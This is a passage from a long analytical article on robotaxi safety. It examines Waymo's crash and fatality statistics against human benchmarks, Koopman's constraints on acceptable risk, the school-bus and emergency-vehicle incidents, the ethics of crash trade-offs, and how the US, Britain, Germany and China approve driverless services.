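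Teoh and colleagues then read the companies' descriptions of the crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. For the driverless Waymos, they answered "yes" 25 times and "maybe" 39 times. To be cautious, they counted both groups, which gave Waymo a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Counting only the "yes" cases would have put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate.

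Waymo avoids much of this judgement by comparing only crashes that led to an injury or set off an airbag. Choosing which human driving to compare against is harder. The company uses police-recorded crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate, and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little. It then gives more weight to the areas where the robotaxis drive most.

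Suppose that human drivers in a hypothetical county have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 10% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.4. If a robotaxi fleet does 60% of its driving downtown, weighting the human rates to match gives a benchmark of 4.4. A fleet with 1.1 crashes per million miles has a crash rate 54% below the unweighted average, but 75% below the weighted benchmark.

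Human crash rates differ just as much between real cities. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its own cars have similar rates in the two cities (0.67 and 0.56), so the reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) mainly because human drivers crash more often there.

Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. They used the whole urban area without weighting it towards the streets where the robotaxis drove, and did not add unreported crashes. They found that the robotaxis' injury crash rate there was 76% lower than the human rate. Waymo's weighting makes more sense for a service that is busiest in the densest districts, but it makes the result depend heavily on the company's modelling.

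Another choice is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. Imagine two human drivers who each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits another car has the same record as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its robotaxis and human drivers. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so counting crashes instead would nearly halve the human benchmark.

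The last step is to allow for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to include them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. NHTSA's estimate is national, and reporting habits may differ in Waymo's cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer in those comparisons.

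Despite these differences, the two analyses have nearly the same overall result for injuries. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, and Waymo found 82%. Waymo's method counts more than twice as many injury crashes per mile as Teoh's for both robotaxis and human drivers, so the ratio between them hardly changes.

### What the record shows about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so even 271 million miles are barely enough to study them. Suppose a fleet causes deaths at an average rate of *r* per mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). This probability falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet has driven *n* miles with no deaths, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is about 3/*n* per mile.

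This gives the distance a fleet must cover to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. The human rate often used in this calculation is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. NHTSA's rate for 2024 was 1.19, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, which shortens the distance to about 252 million miles. At the rate of 1.09, one death raises the 3 to 4.7 and the distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise them to 6.3 and about 578 million miles.

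Driverless Waymos had been in two fatal crashes by mid-March 2026. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* found both in NHTSA's data. In the first, which happened in San Francisco in January 2025 according to Humanoid Liability, a reckless driver hit a line of stationary cars that included a Waymo. In the second, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and was thrown into the path of another car. Neither Waymo could have prevented the death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, lists only the motorcyclist's death.

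Teoh and colleagues' data offer a better comparison for these two crashes than the national death rate, which counts each death once, while a fatal crash often involves several vehicles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about five fatal crashes over the same distance, compared with Waymo's two.

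Two fatal crashes is fewer than the benchmark of five, but the numbers are too small to rule out luck. The 95% interval runs from 95% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to about 50% more. If no other fatal crash happened before the end of June, the benchmark rises to six and the upper end of the interval falls to 20% more.

Waymo's record looks better if we count only deaths that its cars caused, since AGI Friday found none. If there were still none by the end of June, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly below the national rate of 1.19. But the national rate includes deaths for which no driver was to blame, and deaths on freeways and country roads that Waymo's cars hardly use.

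Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths. It points instead to simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. When its software replaced the driver who started the crash, the simulated car avoided every collision, and when it replaced the other driver, the car avoided 82%. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how well the company's simulator reproduces what people and cars would have done.

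In January 2026, the journalist David Zipper published *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Its claim is still correct for deaths but hard to maintain for injuries in Waymo's cities, especially since the IIHS study came out in July. The large fall in serious crashes makes it likely that Waymo's cars are also in fewer fatal crashes, but data on deaths alone cannot yet prove it.

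### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo's safety figures are an obvious target for suspicion because the company chose the benchmark, did the calculations and profits from a good result. But its researchers have published their methods in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. In their 2024 paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles, 85% lower than the human rate of 2.80. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo also lets anyone download the data and repeat the calculations.

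Outside researchers still depend on Waymo for some of the facts. Teoh and colleagues had to use the company's own mileage figures and crash descriptions. Waymo must report injury crashes and would run a legal risk if it hid one, but no national rule requires it to publish its mileage.

Insurance claims provide a partial check, because they do not depend on police reports. Waymo cites two studies with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 3.8 million miles, its cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Over 25 million miles, they had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Swiss Re conducted the larger study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent either.

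Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, objects to comparing new robotaxis full of safety equipment with a human fleet that includes cars more than 20 years old. When the larger Swiss Re study compared Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions in property damage and injury claims each shrank by only two points, to 86% and 90%. The newer human-driven cars therefore had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the whole human fleet. If they also had 20% fewer injury crashes, Waymo's reduction in those crashes would fall from 82% to about 78%.

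Koopman also objects that robotaxis drive at low speeds, on good roads and in mild weather. Matching by county and district partly addresses this, since human drivers in Phoenix don't drive in snow either, and leaving out freeways also helps. But the weighting applies to areas, so a robotaxi on a quiet side street may still be compared with human drivers on the fast road next to it. In Teoh and colleagues' study, nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers', so the robotaxis' conditions were not easier in every way. Nobody has published the mileage by speed limit or time of day needed to settle this.

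The average driver may also be too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than humans does not make a car "safe". A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be useful, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. However, a careful driver with half the average risk would still have almost three times Waymo's rate of injury crashes.

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so their injury figures make their driving look somewhat safer than it is. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis, 31 involved an empty car. Of those, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. Empty cars can't explain most of the gap between Waymo's injury figures and the benchmark, because a Waymo's own airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off were 95% below the benchmark.

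Empty driving matters mainly because it adds traffic. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If every mile with a passenger requires another mile without one, the 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile driven becomes about 64% per passenger-carrying mile. Taxis with human drivers also run empty between fares, but private cars mostly do not. Even so, injury crashes would increase only if more than five robotaxi miles replaced each mile of human driving. The result could be worse for passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus, since public transport is safer than cars.

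Supporters of robotaxis argue that other people cause most of the cars' crashes. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes involving a driverless Waymo in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24, something else ran into it. Koopman replies that blame is the wrong test, because a good defensive driver also avoids crashes that would be someone else's fault.

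Waymo's cars perform well but unevenly on that test. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against a benchmark of 169, a reduction of only 48%. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, although the interval for the second figure just includes no difference. A car has limited control over whether the driver behind hits it, but braking unnecessarily makes a crash more likely.

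Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi. In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge, and two other vehicles collided as one tried to get round it. The human benchmark has the same gap, because police records omit vehicles that were not hit. Only two of the 78 crashes were of this kind, so the omission is probably small, but it leaves out a type of harm that robotaxis may be especially likely to cause.

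Koopman warns that each change to the software, the vehicle or the service area makes past miles a weaker guide to future ones. Most of Waymo's analyses combine every version it has run without a driver, because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to compare. However, the reduction in injury crashes was 82% both before and after Waymo added the 100 million miles from the first half of 2026, which make up 37% of the total. Recent versions therefore cannot have been much worse on average than earlier ones. A faulty update could still reach the whole fleet before many crashes had revealed the fault. Waymo relies on tests before each release to catch such faults, and the public has much less information about those tests.

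Finally, critics ask why roads have not become safer in cities with robotaxis. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. But Waymo drove only 13.5 million miles there in 2024. Even if every one of those miles replaced a human-driven mile, Waymo's own benchmark suggests they would have prevented only about 80 injury crashes, about 55 of which police would have recorded. Other changes in the city's traffic could easily hide an effect that small. The city totals are therefore not evidence against Waymo's figures, but they show that robotaxis have changed road safety very little so far.

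### What other companies publish

A crash rate requires a count of crashes and a count of miles. Outside Waymo, at least one of them is usually missing. This was the position in spring 2026:

| Company | Crash reports | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Public, with descriptions | Published for each city |
| Tesla | Public, with most details removed | No usable figure |
| Zoox | Public, with descriptions | No usable figure |
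| Apollo Go (China) | No public data | Company total of over 118 million |

Tesla reported nine robotaxi crashes to NHTSA between mid-June and mid-December 2025. AGI Friday found that Tesla was the only one of about ten companies to withhold its crash descriptions as confidential business information. Its mileage is also hard to interpret, because some trips had a safety driver behind the wheel and others had a monitor in the passenger seat, who may have prevented some crashes. A crowdsourced tracker estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 456,000 miles in Austin. By Waymo's benchmark for that city, human drivers would have one or two injury crashes over that distance, and Tesla reported two in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. This record would be too short to show whether the cars are better or worse than human drivers, even if the mileage were exact.

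Zoox, a robotaxi company that operates in Las Vegas, reported five crashes with injuries between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, some with a test driver on board, according to Understanding AI. Five crashes could be a good result or a terrible one, depending on how many miles the cars drove. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and that only Waymo voluntarily provides its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving.

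Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. That is enough for a useful comparison of injury crashes, but the Chinese government does not publish crash data for robotaxi services. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about crashes. A lack of reported crashes in China is therefore not evidence of safety. Waymo's results don't show how safe Chinese robotaxis are either, because they depend on Waymo's own software, cars and choice of streets.

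## Does it matter who is harmed and what kind of mistake the machine makes?

A crash rate adds up harm regardless of who suffers it or why. Philip Koopman, who teaches computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, uses an imaginary case to argue that both matter. Suppose every car in the United States became driverless tomorrow and yearly road deaths fell from about 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims were children on marked crossings in school zones, each hit by a speeding car that had just run a red light.

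Koopman does not expect this to happen, but uses the case to test the idea that safety requires only a positive risk balance. By that standard the change is a clear success because it saves 30,000 lives a year. He expects the public to reject it and thinks they would have good reason. Only 7,522 pedestrians of all ages died on American roads in 2022, so children on foot would be in far more danger than they are now, while everyone else would be perfectly safe.

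Part of the objection is the size of the risk to each child. With roughly 55 million schoolchildren in the country, each would have about a 1 in 5,500 chance of dying this way in a given year, nearly twice the British limit for members of the public. The kind of mistake matters too. A person who sped through a red light outside a school would be a reckless driver, and it is hard to see why a company should be judged less harshly for the same act. The deaths also all have the same cause, so somebody could presumably prevent them. Koopman calls failures that share a cause or fall on one group "risk hot spots," even where total harm is low.

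Another of his imaginary cases involves no lawbreaking and no obvious fault. Robotaxis remove all risk of death for their affluent riders but triple it for poorer people on foot. Tripling the 2022 figure gives about 22,600 pedestrian deaths a year. Total deaths would still fall by more than 40%, but risk would shift from riders to pedestrians. Waymo's record so far shows no such shift, since injuries to pedestrians have fallen by more than injuries overall.

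### Safety as a set of limits

Koopman's alternative comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing". Instead of making one number as good as possible, a decision-maker sets a minimum for each requirement and looks for an option that meets them all. Koopman proposes eight for driverless cars:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles cause |
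| Defensive driving | Avoiding crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, whoever is to blame |
| No transfer of risk | No substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall |
| Obedience to road rules | No violations, except where a reasonable human driver would also make one |
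| Non-negligence | No behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence |
| Industry standards | Conformity with the car industry's own safety and security standards |
| Transport system risk | No rise in deaths per head of population through extra traffic or the loss of safer public transport |

A car that fails any of these is unacceptable, however well it does on the rest. Once it passes them all, Koopman sees no reason to keep it off the road until it is perfect.

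Absence of unreasonable risk is the standard behind vehicle recalls and much of car safety engineering. It requires that no identified hazard remain at a level society would judge unreasonable. The standard works well for faults that somebody can name, such as a steering wheel that comes off, but a model that crashes more often than others for no reason anyone can find will pass. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like a typical 18-year-old. This fleet meets the standard because it has no particular fault to recall, but it lacks a positive risk balance because it makes the roads more dangerous than they are with today's mix of drivers. The cars that kill only schoolchildren have a positive risk balance but fail the standard because they have an obvious defect.

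A single event can trigger a recall, long before there are enough crashes for statistical analysis. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted where and when its cars could drive that same day, and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. A letter from NHTSA (2026) confirms that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June because the software might let them drive into freeway construction zones. Such recalls can be carried out without taking the cars to a garage, since the company can change the software or the permitted routes remotely.

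### The utilitarian reply

Utilitarians judge an outcome by the total wellbeing of everyone affected. They can agree that Koopman's imaginary world is horrible and still prefer it to the present one, because rejecting it would mean 30,000 more deaths a year just to spread them more evenly. Slotkin's complaint about double standards depends on similar reasoning. Allowing for the victims' ages does not change the result. If each child loses 70 years of life and each of today's victims loses 35 on average, the yearly loss still falls from 1.4 million years of life to 700,000.

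The risk is also less unequal than it looks, because everyone is a child once. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. In a driverless world with 10,000 road deaths a year, roughly 1 in 360 of those babies would eventually die on the road, compared with 1 in 90 at today's rate. A person choosing which world to be born into would have good reason to choose the driverless one. This argument does not work for the affluent riders and the poorer pedestrians, because many of those pedestrians will never ride regularly.

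A utilitarian would also want the red-light fault fixed immediately, because that would be an easy way to save another 10,000 lives. The disagreement is about whether the cars are acceptable until then. Under Koopman's rule they are not, which is hard to defend with 30,000 lives a year at stake. He thinks acceptance will begin with cars that meet every constraint, even if they save somewhat fewer lives at first. In practice the choice is rarely all or nothing, because a company can often keep its cars away from the danger without withdrawing them.

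### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Drivers must then stop and wait, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so.

Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August update changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software calculated that they were blocking it. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

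Austin ISD (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo on 20 November that it had recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place, although some of those cars may not yet have received the fix. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo would not suspend its service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

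One of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car sent remote assistance a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other passenger vehicles passed the bus during the stop.

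Koopman sets his limits by comparison with human drivers, who set a low standard on that street. Nobody has published how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass stopped buses, so it is unclear which are worse. Waymo's safety board looked at rates for human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the company left them out of its filing. Even if the rates were equal, the mistakes would differ because a person who passes a bus has no effect on how the next person drives, while a fault in shared software can recur in any of Waymo's cars until engineers fix it. A good fix also reaches all of the cars.

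NHTSA is now investigating whether this fix was good enough. It opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most could have come after the fix even if the cars had improved a lot, because NHTSA had almost a year after the fix to collect incidents, compared with about two months between the wide release of the faulty update and the fix. The total number of incidents would help to show whether the fix worked, but it is confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

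### Blocked ambulances and dark traffic lights

A robotaxi can also do harm by standing still. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data that city officials cited at a hearing in March (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that would be about half of Waymo's national fleet, so the number more likely counts stoppages, with some cars stopping more than once.

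People had to retrieve Waymo's cars by hand at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, at least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Even one 40-minute delay can kill a patient, and crash statistics would not include that death.

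The cars had stopped out of caution, to wait for answers from overloaded remote staff. Asking for confirmation is sensible for one car at one broken traffic light, but not for hundreds of cars at once. Koopman's examples of hot spots include this kind of problem, where a vehicle reduces its own risk by stopping but creates a risk for other people. Human drivers would have reacted to the dark signals in various ways, and few would have waited for remote staff to tell them they could proceed.

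Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a regional power cut, so its cars don't have to ask for help at each dark signal. This should keep them moving, but it also removes a human check at the intersections where it might have been useful. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, when far more people would need ambulances.

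Emergency crews have had trouble with robotaxis on ordinary nights as well. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked a street in Austin, forcing an ambulance responding to a mass shooting at a bar to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism's *Immovable Object*. Officials later said that as many as five Waymos had blocked emergency crews that night, according to a headline collected by the AI Incident Database.

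In July, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told driverless car companies to explain by the end of the month how they would solve the problem. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), he called the failures a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Safety engineers use "functional insufficiency" when a system works as designed but the design cannot cope with a situation. Morrison was therefore treating the blockages as a safety defect, even without a crash. Human drivers also get in the way of ambulances, and no public figures show whether robotaxis do so more often per mile.

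### From crash dilemmas to everyday driving

Ten years ago, much of the debate about whom a driverless car should harm concerned a far rarer event, an unavoidable crash in which the car has to hit one person or another. Researchers adapted this case from the trolley problem, a thought experiment by the English philosopher Philippa Foot in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

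In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people tended to favour cars that would save the most lives, even by sacrificing their own passengers, but were reluctant to buy one. In a successor study, the Moral Machine, people chose between possible victims of a crash. The results, published in 2018, showed a general preference for saving more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and humans over animals. Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) summarise both studies in *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the Moral Machine data came from about 40 million choices by people in 233 countries and territories, and preferences varied considerably between cultures.

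The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected in 2016 that real driving differs from a trolley problem, in which somebody makes one choice and knows exactly who will die. A car's software makes a continuous series of small adjustments, each with an uncertain outcome. In an example from Liehner and colleagues, one option has an 80% chance of killing the passenger and the other has a 20% chance of hitting five people. The second option will probably hurt nobody, but its expected number of deaths is higher (1 compared with 0.8, if everyone hit would die). Nyholm and Smids concluded that designers should aim to divide risk fairly among road users instead of making rules about whom to sacrifice.

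Speed is one of the settings that affect how risk is divided between a robotaxi's rider and pedestrians. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a robotaxi, which starts to brake after half a second and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. From 30 miles per hour, it stops in about 19.5 metres, just short of the pedestrian. From 35, it hits the pedestrian at about 19 miles per hour. The higher speed saves the rider 17 seconds per mile, but the pedestrian bears most of the added danger.

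Following distance works similarly. A short gap endangers the people in the car ahead, who can do little about it. It also forces the robotaxi to brake harder when that car slows, which passes some of the danger to whoever is behind. A long gap is safer for all of them but takes up road space and may hold up traffic. Chen and colleagues note that the philosopher Patrick Lin made the same point about braking and about steering around cyclists. Human drivers make these trade-offs on each trip, mostly without thinking, while a robotaxi company makes them for every trip its fleet takes.

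The older experiments are still somewhat relevant here. If people want their own car to protect them but other people's cars to protect everyone, they may also prefer a service that gets them home faster even if it is somewhat worse for pedestrians. A company competing for riders then has little reason to choose the fairer setting unless it faces pressure from regulators or the public.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules that covered both crashes and the wider division of risk. Under the rules, software in an unavoidable accident must put human life before property and must not choose between people by personal characteristics such as age or sex. The commission allowed general programming to reduce the number of injuries, but said that people who help create the risk must not sacrifice those who don't. According to Chen and colleagues, it also held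 that whoever approves a risky technology bears more responsibility than someone who only uses it.

The German ban on choosing victims by age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, which was to spare the young. The ban still allows a car to take special care around children. Koopman's demand for extra caution near schools is compatible with it, because a robotaxi that slows down outside a school makes a crash less likely for everyone there and does not select a victim.

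Researchers have since paid more attention to ordinary situations where the right action is unclear. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, and showed them a video of an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The passenger will be late for an important meeting if the car slows down. The opposite lane is empty, but the car may not legally cross the solid double yellow lines to use it.

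Waiting behind the cyclist obeys the law but delays the passenger. Squeezing past within the lane endangers the cyclist, and crossing the lines gives the cyclist room but breaks a rule. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the law. Suryana and colleagues propose letting a car depart from a rule, within limits, when strict obedience would undermine something more important. Koopman's list allows similar exceptions. But such flexibility can go wrong, as in Waymo's school bus fault, where the software put keeping out of the bus's way ahead of staying stopped for it. Developers who let a car make exceptions also have to decide which rules it may never break for the sake of traffic flow. The views of eighteen experts don't show which exceptions cyclists or parents would accept.

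## Who gives permission, and do the people exposed have a say?

Before a robotaxi can operate commercially, somebody has to accept the vehicle as fit for the road, and somebody has to let a company carry paying riders in it. Countries assign these decisions to different bodies, and the people who share the street with the car rarely make either decision.

| Place | Who vouches for the vehicle | Who permits the service |
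|---|---|---|
| California | The maker | Two state agencies |
| Texas | The maker | The state |
| Britain | The national government | National authorities, with the consent of the local taxi licensing authority |
| Germany | A federal agency | A state authority, for a defined area |
| China | National ministries and cities, through pilot schemes | City governments |

### Self-certification in the United States

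American car makers can sell a new model without the government's approval, as they certify for themselves that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers, but none sets a minimum for how well software must drive. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million project to help write the first such standards. Until they exist, a robotaxi built from an ordinary car, like Waymo's Jaguars, can meet every federal standard even if no one outside the company has examined its driving.

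A car with no steering wheel or pedals is harder to certify, because the people who wrote the standards assumed a human driver. Zoox certified its robotaxi, which has neither, and in 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the vehicle complied. The investigation ended in 2025, when NHTSA granted an exemption for demonstration rides. Just Auto reports that, in return, Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all the standards.

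Zoox needed a second exemption to charge for rides. *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the public until 10 April 2026 to comment on the application, and NHTSA granted it on 30 July. The exemption covers parts of eight standards. Some, such as the rules on keeping the windscreen clear, matter little in a car without a driver, but others concern brakes and protecting passengers in a crash. The legal ground was that full compliance would keep off the market a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under authorisations that NHTSA can widen as the technology matures. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive noted that Zoox also had to satisfy regulators in Nevada and California before charging riders there.

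On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Instead of asking for an exemption, Tesla told the regulator, NHTSA, that the cars met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit the day service began. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards did not apply to the car.

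The dispute is over the word "applicable." A rule about how a brake pedal must work could mean that every car needs a pedal, or only that a pedal must work properly if the car has one. In June, NHTSA proposed a rule to allow robotaxis without brake pedals, and it was still pending at the end of July, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The proposal suggests that the agency reads the existing standard as requiring a pedal. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA quoted by Techdirt, took the audit as a sign that the agency was very frustrated with Tesla, since it had made clear through the Zoox case that it expected companies to apply for exemptions. The cars were already carrying riders when the audit began. Under self-certification, a company can start operating on its own generous reading of the rules before any dispute over that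 reading is settled.

Federal law leaves licensing, insurance and traffic rules to the states, so each state decides whether a car may use its roads without a driver. A 2017 Texas law let driverless cars operate without a special permit and barred cities from regulating them. Austin's school district could therefore ask, but not order, Waymo to stay off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. The state has since introduced its own authorisation, under the law reported in ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

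### Approval in advance: Britain, Germany and China

In Britain, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving before anyone may use it that way. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

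The second aim is a positive risk balance. The first is stricter, because the average driver is not always careful or competent. British criminal law already uses a similar phrase: driving is dangerous if it falls far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that test to a single manoeuvre, such as overtaking on a bend, but turning it into a crash rate is much harder because nobody knows how often careful and competent drivers crash. The safety principles will have to spell out most of what the standard requires, for example whether a car with an excellent crash record can still fail because it drives past stopped school buses.

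The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025. It planned to allow small pilots of paid driverless services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had been on London's streets for several months, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes*.

British local authorities have more power over robotaxis than most American cities do. A company that wants to run a service resembling a taxi needs a permit from national authorities, who may grant it only if the local taxi licensing authority consents. In London, that authority is the mayor's transport agency. San Francisco had no such power to refuse. The national authorities must also consult the emergency services and highway authorities that the service is likely to affect.

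Under a 2021 German law, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority approves the area where it will drive. A named technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off or authorise a manoeuvre. Carscoops notes that Germany was the first European country to allow driverless vehicles on public roads, but most of the test permits it has issued are for Level 3, where a driver must be ready to take over. Waymo plans to start in Munich by having people drive its cars to map the streets, and does not plan to carry paying riders there until towards the end of 2027. The European Union adopted its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, but limited them to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year.

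In China, city governments have mainly decided whether driverless taxis may operate. Companies usually move through stages, from testing with a person on board to charging fares with no staff on board, and each city decides when to allow the next stage. The transport ministry's 2023 trial guidelines allow fully automated taxis to use remote staff instead of onboard staff only if the city government agrees, and call for at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. Waymo, by comparison, had one agent on duty for about 43 cars. Residents don't have much of a say, even though the decisions are local. Taxi drivers in Wuhan complained publicly in 2024 that Apollo Go was taking their livelihoods, but there was no elected council with power over the permits that they could appeal to.

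### San Francisco's objections

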